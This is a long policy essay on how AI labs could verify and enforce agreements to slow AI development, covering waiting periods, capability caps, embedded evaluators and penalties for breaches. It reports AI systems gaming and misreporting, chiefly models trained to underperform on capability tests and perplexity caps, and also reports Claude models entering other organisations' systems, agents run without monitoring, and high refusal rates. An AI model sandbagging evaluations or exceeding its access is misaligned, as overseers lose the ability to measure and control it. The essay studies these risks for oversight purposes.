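Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes limiting how soon a lab may use a model instead of how strong the model may be. According to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the essay calls for a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to work on its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

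Every lab can measure a limit set in days the same way. The rule directly addresses the danger that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow, but it doesn't address other dangers. Anthropic's wording of its pledge would allow the lab to sell the model on the first day, and barring a model from AI research doesn't make it any safer if it can help with a weapon.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait per model hopelessly short. Even if runaway self-improvement takes six generations of models, which is an optimistic assumption, the waits add up to only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay is smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would have doubled their pace, 14 days without it sets them back by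 seven days.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is probably a bigger sacrifice than the 14-day wait, and it didn't require anyone to agree on a measure.

The waiting period does require a shared measure of capability, because labs have to know which models it applies to. Anthropic's pledge covers every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law would cover much stronger ones. Labs would need a shared index, perplexity test or something similar to settle whether a model is much stronger.

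### How labs could game each limit

Labs normally want high scores, so test designers worry about models that have seen the answers. Under a cap, labs want their models to look weak, which is much easier. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur.

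Anyone would notice that, but a lab could be subtler. Suppose the limit is 0.75 and a model's loss before any tampering is 0.70, which breaks the limit because a lower loss means a stronger model. The lab trains the model to give the right token a probability of 0.01 percent instead of 50 percent in one case in a hundred. The average loss rises by about 0.085, to 0.785, so the model appears to be safely within the limit even though it has kept nearly all of its useful ability.

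| Limit | How a lab could game it | How that might show |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Spoil the model's predictions for a few tokens | A few tokens cause much of the loss, and a little extra training makes it drop |
| Training compute | Split one large run into several smaller ones | The lab's chips did far more work than its declared runs explain |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Use weak prompts, allow little time, or train the model to fail | Outside testers or users get much more out of the same model |
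| Capability index | Hold the model back on the tests that count most | It does much better on new tests than its index predicts |
| Waiting period | Improve models in small steps, or label capability work as safety research | Large gains over a year with hardly any waits, or heavy use of the new model in training code |

Most of these signs are visible only to someone with access to the lab's records or models. Outsiders can learn a little from the market, because a lab that sells a model has to persuade customers that it is good, and low official scores would look suspicious if customers were delighted. But a lab that keeps its strongest model for its own research has no customers to persuade, and self-improvement is most worrying in that case.

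Some changes are also hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues consider a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once, or splits text in an unusual way. The company might have good engineering reasons for either change, but its perplexity would no longer measure the same thing. They expect labs to amend the standard as such cases come up, and think even its simple form would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party settled disputes.

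Using several limits together would make cheating harder. For instance, labs could stop pretraining at an agreed loss on a shared text, and wait 90 days before using any model that gains more than ten points on a shared index to work on its successors. A lab that spoiled a few tokens to get past the first rule would still face the second. But each added measure gives the labs one more thing to disagree about before they sign.

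### What builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues' main reservation about a perplexity cap is *overhang*, progress that accumulates while a limit keeps labs from using it. Researchers would keep finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If someone stole those methods, or a lab broke the agreement, most of the progress the cap had prevented could follow quickly. Other limits leave something unused too. A lab that moves its chips from capability research to safety work can move them back, and a lab in a waiting period already has the stronger model.

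Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because the time gained is useful even if some of the progress comes back later. In an agreement with no enforcer, though, overhang also affects how long the parties will keep their word. The reward for breaking a fixed cap grows every month, because a lab that cheats can use everything it has discovered since the cap began, which after two years could give it an enormous lead. With a 90-day wait, cheating gains a lab at most 90 days' head start on each model, so the temptation is about the same in the second year as in the first.

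## Checking compliance without powers of inspection

No rival or evaluator has a right to see a lab's records, so outsiders must rely on what the lab shows them or what insiders tell them.

### How the chance of detection affects cheating

Suppose a lab secretly breaks an agreement and its rivals have a 10 percent chance of noticing each month. The chance that the breach stays hidden for six months is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If the rivals' monthly chance of noticing is 50 percent, the chance that it stays hidden that long drops to 0.5⁶, or under 2 percent.

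The earlier condition for an agreement to hold assumed a fixed lag before the rival responded. If the rival instead has a chance p of noticing each month and then races for good, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P)).

With the original payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a cheater gains 2 a month until someone notices and loses 2 a month afterwards. If d is 0.9, p must be at least 11 percent, so a 10 percent chance isn't quite enough. If the race is more likely to end soon and d is only 0.8, p must be at least 25 percent.

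Several weak checks can together make a breach hard to hide. If three independent checks each have a 10 percent chance of detecting a breach each month, the chance that it stays hidden for six months is only 15 percent. But if all three rely on the same company records, one gap in those records could cause them all to miss it.

| Check | What it can see | Who can end it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
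| Self-report | What the company looked for and chose to include | The company, unless a law requires the report | Staff time and embarrassment |
| Outside review of documents | Weak arguments and some unpublished evidence | The company | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, including training and internal use of models | The company | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
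| Tests by a rival | How the models behave | Either lab | A competitor learns the models' weaknesses |
| Staff who speak out | Whatever they work on, including the reasons for decisions | Nobody entirely, though the company can deter them | Little until someone speaks |
| Hardware | How the chips that carry it have run | Whoever controls the chips' rules | New chips and less freedom to use them |

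### Companies that report on themselves

Self-reports can be surprisingly frank. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several admissions from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left these out, but readers still can't tell what the report omits.

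Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what its models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how it found the four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did in tests, and found three cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. So preparing for an outside check improved the company's own account before METR had reached a conclusion.

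Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Labs struggle to share details privately for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Rivals in an agreement would therefore depend on published evidence too.

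### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can compare what a company publishes with what it keeps back. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions.

METR's October 2026 review covered one part of the August report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report and had no employee-like access.

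Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't overturn the conclusion that risk was low, because that conclusion rested on the limits of the models' abilities. But as models improve, it will depend more on monitoring, which a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated.

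### Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators

Reviewers who work from documents see only what the company wrote down, and testers of a finished model start only after development is over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show what models do inside the company before release, or whether the company monitors all of that use.

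Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify that the lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the plan's terms in full. Amodei called the evaluators' access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

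Amodei's precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest national banks. They have a legal right to see a bank's books, and the agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR has neither power. But bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes its findings, which is more useful to rivals who want to know whether a promise is being kept.

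Supervisors may fail to act even when they are on site. Wells Fargo had resident examiners while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2017 their agency's own review found that the examiners had known of 700 related complaints in 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly.

### What Anthropic and its rivals had done by December

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Boero stresses that the company can't veto their conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can require them to remove material in predefined categories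 of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It set itself a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them.

This access makes leaks more likely. In an August post on its security, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

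Other labs have only partly followed this example. OpenAI promised similar access in September, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October on a pilot in which METR found several new vulnerabilities at the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which covered one month and examined the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced embedded teams since. The auditors they are due to hire under the White House Accord may see far less than an employee does.

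For now, then, Anthropic's rivals can probably learn more about Anthropic than it can about them. Even if every lab admitted evaluators, those evaluators might use different methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that such inconsistency makes evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. To check a common limit, labs would need their evaluators to run the same tests.

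### Who pays, who publishes and what follows bad news

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, too close to the company and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

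Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's findings a month after Gyges wrote this, which answers part of the objection. Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied. The table compares the October review with a September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
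|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 test, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, only minor changes |
| Research speed-up, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

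METR was shown the most information in November, but it could publish the least of what mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, but the assessment was about how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, which rivals would need to know in an agreement to slow down. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

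METR did the Mythos 5.1 test without pay, which removes one source of pressure but not the fear of losing access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a slightly awkward choice by that standard because, although it is far too large to depend on Anthropic, the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to Accenture's clients.

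An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits are much more accurate when the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in 2013 that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Gujarat had a regulator that could punish polluters, so the drop in pollution may not carry over to AI labs. But even without a regulator, labs could pay into a shared fund that assigns each of them an evaluator.

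The best example of an unwelcome finding comes from May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see the criticism that prompted the changes. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access, which is encouraging, but the criticism didn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

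A finding can also come too late to affect a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, when Anthropic had moved on to newer models.

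### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A rival lab has the skill to test a model and a strong motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were worse than o3 at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. On one test of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more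 often and made more mistakes.

Neither lab simply praised itself, which makes the results more believable. But tests of public models couldn't reveal what either lab was training. A rival could use such an exercise to check a promise about how a released model behaves, but not a cap on training or a waiting period.

Either lab can also stop cross-testing. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. If labs relied on cross-testing to check compliance with an agreement, a commercial dispute could end the checks when the labs trusted each other least.

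### Staff who speak out

Employees can see things that no test reveals, such as whether managers delayed a model for safety or because they were short of chips. A breach is more likely to come out when more people know about it. If each has a 1 percent chance of speaking out in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent when 200 people know and 5 percent when five do. Whistleblowing should therefore work better against a large secret training run than against a quiet decision by a few executives. It may also become less effective as AI agents take over people's work.

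Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the news site Vox exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk.

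California's Senate Bill 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Since the act requires these developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reports a breach of the framework should be covered. An employee who reports a breach of a private agreement with rivals might not be, unless the breach also creates a substantial danger of catastrophe. Labs could fix this by writing the agreement into their frameworks.

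### Chips that could prove how a lab used them

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a way to check a limit on training without showing anyone the model. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. This processor would hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about what the chip had done. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key, and it could also permanently disable the chip.

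Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a lab trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Rivals could verify that the lab had stayed under the cap without learning by how much. This would help because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, close competitors take more risks when they know who is ahead.

The second processor could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run until several governments had approved it. If the owner of the chips alone controls the rules, the owner can drop them, but if a group of states controls them, the hardware comes close to being the enforcer that AI developers lack. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they installed an update every few months, so that the group could amend the rules.

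Nobody has yet built the full system. Some AI chips can already encrypt data and verify part of what they run, and Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible. They expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. American and Chinese labs would each have to trust the factories that made the devices, and replacing existing chips would be expensive. A signed record covers only the chips that produced it, so the parties would still need to know what other chips each lab had.

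Counting operations is an easier use of the devices than confirming that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to do both, but they describe making such tests reliable as a very difficult open problem, since a lab could train its model to underperform on them.

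## Making a breach costly

An evaluator, an employee or a signed record from a chip may reveal that a lab has broken its word, but somebody still has to penalize the lab. Without an enforcer, that job falls to people who are free to do nothing, such as journalists, customers, investors, rival labs and the lab's own staff.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lab could earn $500 million by releasing a model before it finishes the safety tests it promised, and outsiders notice such breaches 30 percent of the time. If the lab keeps the money either way, cheating pays on average unless the loss on being caught, L, is large enough that

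0.3 × L > $500 million.

So L must exceed about $1.67 billion. If the people who notice a breach act on it only half the time, the lab pays in 15 percent of cases and L must be twice as large.

| Chance that the lab pays for a breach | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 15% | $3.33 billion |
| 30% | $1.67 billion |
| 60% | $0.83 billion |
| 90% | $0.56 billion |

These are large sums even for a frontier lab. If the penalty is lost customers, and the lab makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, then at the 30 percent rate it would have to lose more than $3.3 billion in sales, a third of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. Existing fines are much smaller. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation would deter only breaches worth less than $900,000. The EU could fine the same company $300 million, which would deter breaches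 worth up to $90 million.

### Who has to act

| Penalty | Who must act | What it costs them | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, watchdogs, evaluators | Time, and perhaps an evaluator's access | The promise is too vague to prove a breach |
| Loss of membership or shared information | The other labs in the group | The expelled lab's own warnings | Its users would be less safe, and it might sue over a boycott |
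| Refusal by customers | Businesses and individuals | The trouble of switching, perhaps to a worse model | One customer makes little difference |
| Refusal by insurers | Insurance companies | Lost premiums | They can't tell careful labs from careless ones |
| Refusal by investors | Shareholders and lenders | Lost returns | The breach may have made the lab more profitable |
| Departure of staff | Employees | Pay, shares and influence inside the lab | They hope to do more good by staying |
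| Suspension of restraint | Rival labs | More danger for everyone, including themselves | They would rather save the agreement |

Punishing a lab is a collective action problem too. Suppose 5,000 businesses each spend $1 million a year on a lab's model, and switching would cost each of them $200,000. If they all left, the lab would lose $5 billion a year in sales. But a business that leaves alone pays $200,000 to remove only 0.02 percent of those sales. Unlike open-source developers, who can take the code when they fork a project, it also can't take the model with it. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish strangers, but businesses may be less willing to.

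Employees are in a better position than customers, because a rival will often hire them on good terms. But if the people who care most about safety leave first, the lab may become less careful.

### robots.txt, a rule with no penalty

Since 1994, website owners have used a file named robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to stay out of. Programs can ignore the file, and for most of its history they faced no penalty for doing so. Search engines had little reason to ignore it, because website owners generally wanted people to find their sites. In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 announcement from the internet company Cloudflare, Lee and Becker describe the bargain that held for 30 years, in which search engines copied pages and sent visitors in return.

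AI companies send far fewer visitors to websites. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, cites a study of Google searches in March 2025, which found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. More website owners therefore told AI programs to stay out, just as their pages became more valuable to AI companies.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how 130 self-declared bots responded when a university changed the instructions in its robots.txt file. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter and complying meant giving up more access. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

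TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found in its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent. Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30 percent by the fourth quarter. This is a steep rise for a single year, but TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and some of the rise may have come from site owners forbidding more pages rather than from bots changing their behavior.

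Some companies say they aren't breaking the rule. PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, would obey robots.txt. OpenAI argues that the file may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity and Google take a similar view, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. In TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in the file.

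Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, checked what such programs do by asking AI services about pages on their own websites and reading the server logs. Anthropic's program made 99.9 percent of its page requests within an hour after requesting robots.txt. They saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's or xAI's programs. The websites allowed every visitor, so the test couldn't detect a program fetching a forbidden page, but a program that never requests robots.txt is unlikely to follow its rules. xAI's program also presented itself as an ordinary browser, which makes it hard for a website owner to know whom to blame.

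If we count from when the rule became a burden, robots.txt lasted perhaps two or three years at OpenAI, not 30. Anthropic's record is more encouraging, since the company seems to have kept following the rule after rivals stopped.

### From requests to locks

Website owners responded by trying to make access harder. By mid-2025, the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen 336 percent in a year, according to TollBit. But blocking can hurt the owner. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

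A single website also has little power over OpenAI. Cloudflare has more, because over 20 percent of web domains use its services. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked AI training crawlers and programs like ChatGPT-User by default from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. Lee and Becker also warn that bots abusing owners' stated preferences will lose their "Verified" status, and with it the chance of being let in. This spares each owner from catching and punishing the bot alone. But a program posing as a browser has no status to lose, so the threat works best on companies that identify their bots honestly.

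Website owners have also gone to court, where technical barriers have counted for more than requests not to crawl. In December 2025 a judge rejected part of a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling that robots.txt doesn't control access, since a crawler can get in by "impertinently disregarding the request". Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that another court dismissed some of Reddit's claims but let it pursue the claim that two companies had unlawfully evaded tests designed to keep bots out of Google's search results. Reddit hasn't won yet, but owners who install a technical barrier may be able to get courts to act against companies that evade it.

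New written standards have made less progress. The IETF AIPREF working group is working on a common way to state whether AI developers may use a page, but it failed to reach consensus on its main drafts and doesn't plan to create any means of enforcement. By July 2026 one of its two drafts had expired, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

### Responsible Care, a threat nobody carried out

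The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because of the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

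King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that factories must file with the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous each one was, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product.

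Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In one set of statistical models they improved significantly more slowly, but not when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the code made members worse, but more confident that it didn't help them improve faster.

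The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members made cuts faster than before, while members kept to about their earlier pace. One explanation is that membership protected companies from scrutiny and shifted the pressure onto non-members. Another is that members reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The models also explained only a small part of the variation between companies, so the results are fairly good evidence against a large benefit from membership but don't rule out a small one.

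The code later became stricter. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping to improve the code. If the report is right, publicity had an effect, but only because the government had forced factories to publish the data King and Lenox needed.

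### INPO, peers with a regulator behind them

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had shown that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account, Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

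The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced engineers, including some from other companies, to inspect each plant and rate it from 1 (excellent) to 5. The ratings are not public, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant scores badly has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers, and they know enough about reactors to dismiss a weak excuse.

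A low rating can also cost a company money, because the industry's own insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer can do this only if someone competent has inspected the plants, and those inspections help it tell careful companies from careless ones. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident, so each has a financial interest in how the others behave.

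The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind all this and can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO seldom needs to do this as long as companies believe it would. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling, its co-chair Bill Reilly wanted that body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

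It's hard to prove how much INPO achieved, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving researchers no comparison group, and because the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in years of oversight.

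### What separates the three cases

| | robots.txt | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Website owners, if they can identify the bot | Each company checks itself | Visiting engineers |
| Penalty | None at first, now blocking | Expulsion, but never used | Bad ratings, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator |
| Harm to others in the industry from one breach | Little | A worse reputation | Possibly the closure of their own plants |
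| Competition | Intense among AI companies | Substantial | Limited, as many had local monopolies |

INPO differs from the other two in every row, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. The effect of competition is easy to underestimate. When a nuclear plant closed for repairs, most of its customers couldn't switch to a rival, so the owners lost less by being careful.

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand a company's work but don't belong to the industry. They also point out that competition law limits how far companies can punish one another. The chemical industry was protecting its reputation, so it could gain by improving what people believed about its pollution without polluting less. AI labs have the same incentive when they make safety pledges.

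### Penalties available against AI labs

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Labs already resemble INPO's members in that there are few of them and a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all. But a lab also gains customers when a rival gets into trouble, and labs don't share the cost of one another's accidents.

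Publicity is the easiest penalty to use, but labs can dispute what they promised. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their safety policies, all three replied that the rule in question didn't apply to the model. OpenAI made a similar argument about robots.txt. Publicity also harms a lab that sells itself as careful more than one that never did.

OpenAI has lost staff over a broken safety promise. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received that much. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. Five months later, investors put $6.6 billion into the company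 at a valuation of $157 billion, so breaking the promise didn't stop it from raising money.

Other resignations are weaker evidence. Maura Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, but they left before Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, not over a particular broken promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff who stayed at the company publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported that public attention surged over the following days. A resignation may therefore hurt a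 lab more through what the employee says than through the loss of their work.

A large customer that wants fewer limits can also punish a lab for keeping its word, which works against the penalties above. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 because the company wouldn't allow its technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August.

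Insurers could charge careless labs more, but they would need something like INPO's ratings. Without them, insurers may avoid the whole industry. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such exclusions don't reward careful companies. Embedded evaluators could supply the ratings if labs let them share their findings with insurers.

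Investors may become more useful if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, for example by claiming to follow a safety policy it has abandoned. But they would usually have to show that they lost money, and an early release that earns $500 million might raise the share price.

The Frontier Model Forum could expel a member that broke an agreement, and the member would stop receiving warnings about flaws in its models. This would be a poor punishment because attackers could use those flaws against the lab's customers. The Forum could instead suspend the lab's vote and its right to advertise its membership but keep sending urgent warnings. Even then, a group of rivals that punishes a competitor should expect questions about competition law.

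So far the largest penalties for broken promises in technology have come from governments. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of violating an earlier privacy settlement. That is three times the $1.67 billion in the example, but the commission could obtain it because it had power over Facebook.

### When rivals retaliate by racing

Rivals can always respond to a breach by dropping their own restraint, without anyone's permission. But this recreates the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, including for people who don't use the labs' products.

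A threat to end the agreement after any breach can end one that nobody broke. Suppose five labs have agreed to a limit, and each lab has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly appearing to break it. If a single false alarm ends the agreement, it has only a 30 percent chance of surviving a year (0.98 to the power of 60). If the labs wait for a second, independent source to confirm each alarm, and that source is wrong equally often, the chance rises to about 98 percent.

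But requiring a second source makes real breaches harder to prove. If each source independently detects 30 percent of them, both detect only 9 percent, and the loss needed to deter the $500 million breach rises from $1.67 billion to $5.6 billion. Labs could avoid some of this increase by letting one source trigger an investigation but requiring two before anyone retaliates.

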